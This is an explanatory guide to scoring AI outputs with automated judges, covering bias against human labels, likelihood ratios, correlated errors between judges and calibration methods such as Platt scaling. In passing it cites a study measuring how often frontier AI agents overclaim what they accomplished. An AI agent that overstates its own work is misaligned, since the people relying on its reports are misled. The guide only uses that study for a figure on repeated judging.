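# Automated evaluation scores: calibration against human labels and the trade-off with human checking

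## The score, the human label and the quantity being estimated

Automated evaluation means grading an AI system's outputs by machine. A team collects prompts, runs its system on them and gives each answer to a program that returns a score. Where an answer is easy to check, as with arithmetic or code that has to pass a test, the program can be simple. For open-ended answers, such as advice to a customer, teams often use a second language model, which scores the answer against written grading criteria (a rubric). People then label a small part of the same answers, perhaps a few hundred out of thousands, so the team can check how well the machine's scores match the human labels.

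The automated evaluator is the *judge*, and one output together with its prompt is an *item*. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever context the team supplies (rubric, reference answer, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. In this basic form the judge has no other evidence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example where that matters. A booking agent may end its conversation by saying that it has booked the flight, but the real test is whether the reservation exists in the database, which a judge that reads only the conversation cannot check.

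### What a judge returns

The simplest output is a pass or a fail. A rating places the item on a scale. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* gives the example of rating coherence from 1 (nonsensical) to 5 (perfectly logical).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compute a probability score by rescaling the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens to sum to one. If "pass" had probability 0.56 and "fail" 0.14, the score would be 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. This procedure doesn't guarantee that people would approve 80% of the items scored 0.8.

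The judge can also compare two answers and name the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of language models as judges, describes this format along with single-answer grading and grading against a reference solution. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of systems, from 45 pairs for 10 systems to 190 for 20. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences and to shift more when the judge model changes. The order of the answers can also sway a comparison. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after a swap only 65% of the time, and the other two judges tested were less consistent.

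A team can reduce any of these outputs to pass or fail by setting a cut-off on the rating or probability, or by counting a comparison as a pass when its own system's answer wins. For comparisons, the pass rate is then a win rate. This loses information but makes the arithmetic much easier to follow.

### Why teams use judges and still pay people

Teams automate grading because human graders are slow and expensive, and for specialised work the team has to find experts. Automation also lets a team apply the same rubric to this month's system and to next month's. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends automated grading for its scale and consistency. The consistency is only partial, however. Anthropic lists non-determinism among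 the weaknesses of model-based graders, and the Network's guidance warns that a language model's outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

People are still needed because the automated judge is a substitute for their verdict. Under the same guidance, evaluators should validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Zheng and colleagues did this with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 from the public. They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to make automated judges respectable, but it is easy to read too much into it, as an invented example shows.

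### One team, two questions

Suppose a team's system has answered 10,000 customer questions. An automated judge passes 6,000 of the answers, or 60%. If people labelled every answer, they would pass 5,000, or 50%, but the team does not know this. The judge passes 90% of the answers that people would pass (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of those that people would fail (its specificity). So it passes 4,500 of the 5,000 answers that people would pass and 1,500 of the 5,000 that they would fail, 6,000 in total. The team can afford 200 human labels.

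This judge agrees with people on 8,000 of the 10,000 answers (4,500 correct passes and 3,500 correct fails). That 80% agreement is close to what Zheng and colleagues reported for preferences between answers, yet the judge still overstates the system's pass rate by 10 percentage points. The 1,500 wrong passes and 500 wrong fails add up to 2,000 disagreements, but they partly cancel in the pass rate, which is too high by their difference, 1,000 answers in 10,000.

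The team may want to use these scores to judge whether a particular answer is good, for example when deciding whether to send one reply to a customer. They may also want to estimate what share of the system's answers are good, for example when deciding whether to release the system. Ba and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate the average quality of a panel of judges from how far to trust its decision on one item.

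A judge can estimate a system's overall pass rate correctly while getting individual verdicts wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge with this sensitivity and specificity, and shows that its two kinds of error cancel when 75% of the answers are good. The judge then passes 75% of the answers, which matches the true share, although 15% of its verdicts are wrong. It overestimates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75%, and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%.

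### The population, the true rate and the raw rate

The second question is about a population, the full set of items the claim covers. The *true rate* is the share of that population that would pass if people labelled every item, so "true" means true to the human verdict. Lee and colleagues note that this requires people to agree or to settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand. The *raw rate* is the share of items that the judge passes, before any correction.

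The population can be defined in more than one way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the wider definition throughout, treating the questions as a random draw from a large unseen population. This is the natural choice for the invented team, which cares about the questions customers will ask next month as well as the 10,000 it already has. The true rate in that wider population is also 50%.

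Few published evaluations state any uncertainty. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a re-analysis of one public comparison of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

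### Sampling error, bias and the interval

Suppose the team picks 200 answers at random and people label them. One draw might contain 107 good answers (53.5%) and another 94 (47%), even though the true rate is 50%. This scatter is *sampling error*. The usual measure of it is the *variance*, which is the average squared distance between the estimates from repeated draws and their average. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, which is easier to read because it is in the same units as the estimate.

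*Bias* is the difference between the average of those repeated estimates and the truth. An estimate can scatter very little and still be biased, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it equals the bias squared plus the variance.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, contains the quantity being estimated 95% of the time. Miller gives the standard formula for pass or fail scores. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent items, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

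The raw rate of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) = 0.0049, so the interval runs from about 59% to 61%. The true rate of 50% is far outside it.

The formula gives a sound interval for the share of answers this judge would pass, but the team wanted the share people would pass. Miller's method treats the scores as correct, as Lee and colleagues point out, so it has no term for a judge's mistakes. The usual refinements don't correct for those mistakes either. For example, when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the simple formula understates the uncertainty, and on one reading-comprehension test Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the simple one. Tripling the width of the team's interval would stretch it to roughly 57% to 63%, which still excludes the share people would pass.

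### More scores, the same bias

A team that is unsure of its result will be tempted to score more answers, because doing so costs little. The table shows the effect of scoring more answers, with human labels in the last row for comparison. The final column is the root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

| Source of the estimate | Half-width of the 95% interval | Bias | Typical miss |
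|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 100 answers | 9.6 points | +10 points | 11.1 points |
| Judge, 1,000 answers | 3.0 points | +10 points | 10.1 points |
| Judge, 10,000 answers | 1.0 point | +10 points | 10.0 points |
| Judge, 100,000 answers | 0.3 points | +10 points | 10.0 points |
| People, 200 answers | 6.9 points | none | 3.5 points |

A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias, so the interval is less likely to contain the true rate. With 100 answers, the interval includes the true rate of 50% a little under half the time, by chance, and with 1,000 it almost never does. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated this judge on 1,000 items, 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. The interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values.

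Survey researchers know this as the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had a median sample of 2,700 and an average error of 14%. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* reports that two very large surveys in the United States overestimated uptake by 14% and 17%, and a much smaller one by 5%. The errors in those surveys came from who chose to answer, whereas a judge mislabels items that the team may have sampled correctly, but neither kind of error shrinks as the sample grows.

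*Missing data as data* describes the effective sample size of a large, flawed source, which is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For the invented team, the 10,000 raw verdicts have an effective sample size of about 25 randomly sampled human labels.

Biases as large as the assumed 10 points do occur, and from ordinary causes. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment that held the answers fixed and changed only the worked examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples showed acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejections did not distort accuracy in this way, and balancing the examples removed the inflation.

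### Two hundred labels alone

If the team ignores the judge and has people label 200 answers drawn at random, the estimate has no bias, because the human verdict defines the target. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, so the interval is plus or minus about 7 points. A typical result would be about 50%, and probably between 43% and 57%. That range is too wide to detect an improvement of three or four points in the next version. The team would need about 9,600 labels to narrow it to plus or minus 1 point using people alone.

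Anthropic's documentation advises developers to "Prioritize volume over quality", on the grounds that many questions with slightly weaker automated grading are better than a few that people have graded well. That advice fails with these numbers, because the mean squared error of the 10,000 raw verdicts is eight times that of the 200 labels. The raw verdicts would be more accurate if the judge's bias were below about 3.5 points, and "slightly" weaker grading may well refer to a judge with a bias that small. But a team cannot tell whether its judge meets that threshold without human labels to compare against.

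The judge's 10,000 scores give a precise but biased estimate, while the 200 human labels give one that is right on average but imprecise. The team can use the labels to measure the judge's errors, then use that measurement to correct the 10,000 scores. There are several statistical formulas for this, and how much the team gains over using the 200 labels alone depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

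### Four meanings of "coverage"

In discussions of this trade-off, evaluators use the word "coverage" for at least four different quantities. Giving each its own name avoids much confusion. The right-hand column assumes that the team picks 200 of the 10,000 answers at random for human labelling and accepts the judge's verdict on the rest.

| Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coverage | Share of items that the judge scores | 100% |
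| Human-checked share | Share of items that people label | 2% |
| Automatic-decision rate | Share of items on which the judge's verdict stands without a person looking | 98% |
| Interval reliability | How often a stated 95% interval contains the true value | Practically 0% for the raw rate |

Ba and colleagues use "coverage" in the third sense, for the share of decisions a team accepts without review. Lee and colleagues use it in the fourth, which is standard among statisticians. (The International Network's guidance has yet another use, for how much of the relevant range of tasks a benchmark spans.)

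Automated coverage and the automatic-decision rate are the easiest to mix up. If the team had a person check every answer the judge marks as a fail, the judge would still score everything, so automated coverage would stay at 100%. But the automatic-decision rate would drop to 60%, and people would have 4,000 answers to read, twenty times as many as the team can read.

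## What one automated verdict says about one item

A pass or fail from this judge is evidence about what people would decide, but it cannot settle whether the answer is good. If the team accepts a verdict without human review, it treats that question as settled. Medicine and forensic science have a standard way to express how strong such evidence is.

### The likelihood ratio

The judge's sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.70) are the chances that it will match a human verdict that is already known. A person looking at one scored answer has only the judge's verdict and needs to know how likely a human verdict is to match it.

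Doctors reading a test result are in the same position. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, a short statistical note for clinicians, recommend the likelihood ratio for this purpose. For a judge, it is the number of times more probable a verdict is on a good item (one that people would pass) than on a bad one:

- A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3.
- A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.70 = 1/7.

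A ratio above 1 favours "good", a ratio below 1 favours "bad", and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence at all.

To turn the ratio into a probability, the team also needs the base rate, which is the share of good items in the population before anyone sees a verdict. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in terms of odds, the probability that an item is good divided by the probability that it is bad:

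odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 50%, the odds that an answer is good start at 1. A pass raises them to 3, a probability of 75%, and a fail lowers them to 1/7, a probability of 12.5%. Counting gives the same result, since 4,500 of the 6,000 answers that the judge passed are good, as are 500 of the 4,000 that it failed.

Deeks and Altman's rule of thumb is that likelihood ratios above 10 or below 0.1 are strong evidence in most circumstances. Neither of this judge's verdicts is that strong. People tend to overrate such results. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* compares the likelihood ratios implied by clinicians' estimates with the published evidence. For a positive exercise stress test for heart disease, the evidence supports a ratio of 2.0 to 2.7, but the clinicians' estimates implied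 a median of 21. A team that made the same mistake with this judge would think a passed answer was 95% likely to be good, when the correct figure is 75%.

The team also has to estimate these ratios from its human labels. Suppose 100 of the 200 labelled answers are good and 100 are bad, and the judge's error rates in the sample match its true ones. The usual 95% interval for a ratio of two proportions is then about 2.2 to 4.1 for a pass and about 0.08 to 0.26 for a fail. At a base rate of 50%, the interval for a pass corresponds to a 69% to 80% chance that a passed answer is good.

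### The same verdict at different base rates

Suppose the team improves its system until 90% of the answers are good, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. The odds that an answer is good start at 9. A pass raises them to 27, a probability of 96%. A fail lowers them only to 9/7, a probability of 56%, so an answer that the judge has failed is still more likely to be good than bad. This happens with this judge whenever the base rate is above 87.5%.

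| Base rate | Passed item is good | Failed item is good | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 4.5% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 85% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 96% | 56% | 88% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

(The last three columns measure the judge as a whole, and the next part explains them. When good or bad items are very rare, the effect of the base rate is more extreme still.)

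In *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024) imagine a bullet comparison with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If any of 100,000 guns could have fired the shot, the odds are still about 10 to 1 against the matching gun having fired it. If only four guns could have fired it, the odds are thousands to one in favour.

For this reason forensic scientists try to separate the likelihood ratio from the base rate. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* discusses a doping case in which a urine sample might have come from the athlete's sister. The DNA scientist can give the probability of the result if the sample was the sister's, but the probability that it was the sister's depends on other facts, such as whether the athlete has a sister. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* likewise places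 the prior odds outside the expert's field. With automated judges, the likelihood ratios describe the judge, while the base rate describes the system under test and the questions people ask it. A figure such as "a passed answer is 75% likely to be good" depends on both, so it may be false for the next system.

The wording of a verdict is a poor guide to its strength. Aggadi and colleagues reanalysed a study in which many examiners compared the same bullets. For one pair fired from the same gun, 30 of 52 examiners reported an "identification". That term may suggest a likelihood ratio of 10,000 or more, but the responses taken together supported a ratio of about 5.

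An answer of "unsure" can still be evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 firearm examiners made 1,811 comparisons. They answered "inconclusive" for 59 of the 911 pairs from the same gun and 323 of the 900 pairs from different guns, so that answer was more than five times as common when the guns differed. If an automated judge can answer "unsure", that answer therefore needs its own likelihood ratio, as does each point on a rating scale.

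### Why agreement figures move

Teams more often describe a judge by how well it agrees with people. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. For the example judge, it rises from 80% at a base rate of 50% to 88% at a base rate of 90%, because more of the answers are good and the judge is better at recognising good answers than bad ones. But at a base rate of 90%, a program that passed every item without reading it would have an accuracy of 90%, which is higher than the judge's.

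*Cohen's kappa* is meant to remove agreement that would arise by chance. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. At a base rate of 50%, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. At 90%, the judge passes 84% of the answers, so p_e rises to 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.772, and kappa falls to 0.108 / 0.228, or about 0.47. The judge therefore looks better by accuracy, which rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and worse by kappa, though its error rates on good and bad answers have not changed.

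Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert preferences, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute this gap to the benchmark's balanced labels. That seems doubtful, because two equally common labels give a chance agreement of only 50%, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A likelier cause is that their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties. A reader can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how often each label occurs and which items the researchers counted.

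### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so this judge's J is 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60 at every base rate. A program that passes everything has a J of 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it is 0.80 for this judge and always ranks judges in the same order as J.

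Their main argument concerns comparisons between systems. The raw rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of bad items times the judge's rate of wrongly passing them. When one system's raw rate is subtracted from another's, the constant part cancels, leaving

difference in raw rates = J × difference in true rates

If the team's next version raises the true rate from 50% to 60%, this judge's raw rate rises from 60% to 66%. A judge with a higher J would shrink the improvement less and make it easier to detect. Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing a judge because it measures the consistency of two raters, whereas a team making that choice treats the human labels as the truth.

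They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five systems, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulated judges had sensitivities and false-positive rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so about half were worse than guessing. The difference may be larger or smaller among judges a team would seriously consider.

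J doesn't account for how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges screened 1,000 answers, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is better, which follows if the aim is to compare violation rates between systems. It's less clear which judge is better for a decision about one answer. A flag from B is stronger evidence of a violation, with a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 against 5.2, but an all-clear from A is stronger evidence that there is none.

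Judge A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. If missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, the team should prefer A, and otherwise B. Choosing by J sets this ratio without the team having decided it. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that the ratio depends on the base rate, and that J weighs the two errors equally only when the base rate is 50%. With 8.3% violations, J gives one missed violation the same weight as about 11 false alarms. For the invented team at a base rate of 90%, J gives wrongly passing a bad answer nine times the weight of wrongly failing a good one. That might be about right for medical advice but far too high for restaurant tips. Collot and colleagues accept that some safety teams will put catching violations first, and they advise looking at both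 error rates alongside the single score.

The other limitation is that J stays constant only if sensitivity and specificity do. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for two models' answers to the same sets of exam questions. On biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. This may be because a judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. But that can't fully explain Fiedler's result, because Mistral Large, a judge from a third company, showed a similar gap, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

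### Why a second opinion adds less than it seems

A team that finds a ratio of 3 too weak might ask a second judge. Suppose the second judge has the same sensitivity and specificity and also passes the answer. Multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 3 = 9. At a base rate of 50%, this would raise the probability that the answer is good from 75% to 90%.

This multiplication is valid only if the judges err independently. Among bad answers, the second judge must be no more likely to pass those the first judge passed than those the first failed, and the same must hold among good answers. If the second judge copied the first, its pass would add no information and the probability would stay at 75%.

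Real pairs of judges fall in between. Suppose their verdicts have a correlation of 0.4 among the good answers and also among the bad ones. Independent judges would both pass 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad answers. The correlation adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 8.4 points, for a total of 17.4%. Among good answers, the share that both pass rises only from 81% to 84.6%. The ratio for two passes is 84.6 / 17.4, or about 4.9, and the probability that the answer is good is 83%. The second pass multiplies the odds by 1.6, compared with 3 if the judges were independent.

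A correlation of 0.4 between judges' errors is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 language-inference questions, each with 100 human labels, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was still informative. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it. Questions that people also found hard explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

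Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. The nine judges amount to about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges helps very little, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, obtained only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 judges. They used the same family of questions, so the two results are not fully independent.

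Judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known better one. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across providers and architectures. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. A less independent panel can still be more accurate. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven that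 was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes.

Running one judge twice adds even less. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. Repetition can average out random variation in a judge's verdicts, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly consistent between runs but strongly biased by the order of the answers.

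A team that still wants two judges can measure their joint verdicts directly instead of multiplying their separate likelihood ratios. It counts how often the labelled good answers, and the labelled bad ones, received two passes, two fails or a split, then calculates a likelihood ratio for each combination. This doesn't require assuming that the judges are independent, but the counts are small. With 100 bad answers and a correlation of 0.4 between the judges' verdicts, only about 17 would have received two passes.

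## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A likelihood ratio of 3 applies equally to every pass. If the judge also returns a probability score, the team can tell a confident pass from a narrow one. But people may not approve 98% of the answers that score 0.98, so the team compares scores with human labels. If the two don't match, the team fits a function that converts a score into a probability of approval.

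### What calibration means

A judge's scores are calibrated when, for every score s it gives, people approve a fraction s of the items with that score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration depends on the population as well as the judge, so scores can be calibrated for one set of questions and not for another.

Calibration is easily confused with discrimination, correlation and agreement. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank good items above bad ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. *Correlation* measures how closely scores and labels follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. *Agreement* with the human verdicts depends on the cut-off score for a pass. The table compares these measures for three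 invented judges, each scoring a population in which half the answers are good.

| Judge | Average calibration error | AUROC | Correlation | Agreement, passing at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | undefined | 50% |
| Outputs 0.7 for every good answer and 0.6 for every bad one | 45 points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Outputs 0.8 or 0.2, with opposite errors in two languages | 0 overall, 10 points in each language | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |

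A judge that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish answers people approve from those they reject. Another judge might output only 0.6 and 0.7, with people approving none of the answers it scores 0.6 and all of those it scores 0.7. Its scores are badly calibrated, but a team that noticed the pattern could make the judge perfect by replacing 0.6 with 0 and 0.7 with 1.

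The bilingual judge is harder to repair. Suppose half the answers are in English and half in Spanish, and in each language the judge gives 0.8 to half of them and 0.2 to the rest. People approve 90% of the English answers scored 0.8 and 70% of the Spanish ones, which averages to 80%. For answers scored 0.2, the approval rates are 30% and 10%, which average to 20%. The average score is 0.5 in both languages, but people approve 60% of the English answers and only 40% of the Spanish ones. Converting the score alone can't fix this, because English and Spanish answers with the same score need different probabilities.

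The usual checks would miss some of these faults. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screens judges first by their correlation with human scores and then by Cohen's kappa. The judge that outputs 0.6 and 0.7 would pass the first step with a perfect correlation, and neither step tests whether a score can be used as a probability.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives a real example of discrimination without calibration. A model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures, or 10%. Its AUROC was still 0.71. It resolved about 5% of the conjectures to which it had given a chance of 50% to 59%, and three of the eight to which it had given 80% to 89%. The estimates were useful for choosing which conjectures to try, but they were far too high to predict how many the model would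 resolve.

### Measuring calibration with 200 labels

Suppose the team's judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 and passes those above 0.5. The team sorts the 10,000 answers by score, splits the list into five bins of 2,000 and has people label 40 random answers from each bin.

| Bin | Mean score | Approved, of 40 | Observed rate | 95% interval | Score minus observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
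| 1 (fail) | 0.10 | 2 | 5% | 1% to 17% | +5 points |
| 2 (fail) | 0.30 | 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% | +10 points |
| 3 (pass) | 0.70 | 22 | 55% | 40% to 69% | +15 points |
| 4 (pass) | 0.92 | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% | +17 points |
| 5 (pass) | 0.98 | 38 | 95% | 83% to 99% | +3 points |

The totals match the judge's known sensitivity and specificity, but the overall 75% chance that a passed answer is good now separates into 55%, 75% and 95%. (The intervals use Wilson's formula, which behaves better than the standard one when a rate is near 0% or 100%.)

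Plotting the observed rate against the mean score gives a *reliability diagram*. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Here all five fall below it, so the judge's scores are too high at every level.

The plotted points are also uncertain. If the true approval rate in the third bin is 55%, the standard error of its observed rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.079, and 1.96 times that is 15 percentage points. The observed rate will be off by at least that much about 8% of the time. With five bins, the chance that at least one is that far off is about one in seven. A single point away from the diagonal may therefore be due to chance and need no other explanation.

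*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average absolute gap between each bin's mean score and its observed rate, weighted by the bin's share of the items. Here it is (5 + 10 + 15 + 17 + 3) / 5 = 10 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, ECE is only the difference between the average score and the overall approval rate, so errors in opposite directions cancel. With many bins, chance inflates it. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 4 or 5 points with 200 labels in five bins, and about 9 with the same labels in 20 bins. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and labels.

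ECE also gives a perfect result to the judge that always outputs the base rate, which is one reason Afrin and Shihab treat it as secondary. Their main measures include the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the score and the human label, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. Lower is better. The Brier score can be split into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

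The calibration term, which statisticians call reliability, is the average squared gap between score and observed rate, 0.013 for this judge. The discrimination term, or resolution, is the average squared distance of the bins' observed rates from the overall rate of 50%, here 0.112. The uncertainty term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the Brier score of a judge that always outputs the overall rate. Together, the terms give a Brier score of 0.013 − 0.112 + 0.25 = 0.151. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that this split is exact only when scores hardly vary within a bin.

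Splitting the Brier score shows how much a conversion could improve it. Removing all of the calibration error would lower the score from 0.151 to 0.138. The remaining 0.138 is there because the judge often fails to distinguish good answers from bad. The total score alone can mislead. The judge that outputs 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.225, barely better than the uninformative judge's 0.25.

### Fitting a calibration map

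A calibration map converts a raw score into a probability of human approval. The maps below differ mainly in how much they assume about the shape of the relationship between score and probability, and those that assume less need more labels.

With bin averaging, the team replaces every score in a bin with that bin's observed approval rate, so an answer scored 0.92 becomes 75%. This assumes only that answers within a bin are much alike, but each bin needs its own labels. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 points takes 96 labels per bin, or 480 for five bins. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 1,900 labels across the five bins.

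**Platt scaling.** This method fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters. It works with the log-odds of the score, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), and has three steps:

1. Convert each labelled item's score to log-odds.
2. Find the slope a and the shift b that make the observed labels most probable, where the predicted log-odds of approval are a × logit(s) + b.
3. Convert the predicted log-odds back into a probability.

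The team's 200 labels give a slope of about 0.87 and a shift of about −0.72 if we treat every answer as having the mean score of its bin. The negative shift corrects for the judge's tendency to score too high. Because all 200 labels help determine both numbers, the uncertainty in the middle bin falls from about 15 points to 9. However, this method assumes that the log-odds of approval rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the score. If they don't, the curve will be wrong in places even with more labels.

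**Temperature scaling** is Platt scaling without the shift. The team divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which suits a judge whose scores are too extreme for both passes and fails. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which made the method popular, found it the simplest way to correct overconfident networks and often the most effective. Because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, it can do little to correct a judge that scores everything too high.

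| Raw score | Observed approval | After temperature scaling (T = 1.3) | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 35% | 19% |
| 0.70 | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| 0.92 | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| 0.98 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Average | 50% | 59% | 50% |

Temperature scaling barely improves this judge's calibration. It lowers the ECE from 10 points to about 9.5 and makes calibration worse for the lowest scores.

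**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of approval. It orders the items by score and starts with each as its own block. When a block has a lower approval rate than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives them their combined rate, repeating this until the rates never fall. It would leave the five bins unchanged, since their rates already rise. If the third bin had by chance received 30 approvals and the fourth 28, it would have merged them at 72.5%. Applied to single items, it can follow any rising curve, but it will also fit noise in a small sample. A common rule of thumb is to use it only with about 1,000 labels or more.

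With a positive slope, Platt and temperature scaling preserve the order of the items, so this judge's AUROC stays at about 0.88. Isotonic regression can add ties. None of these methods can identify which answers the judge has scored wrongly.

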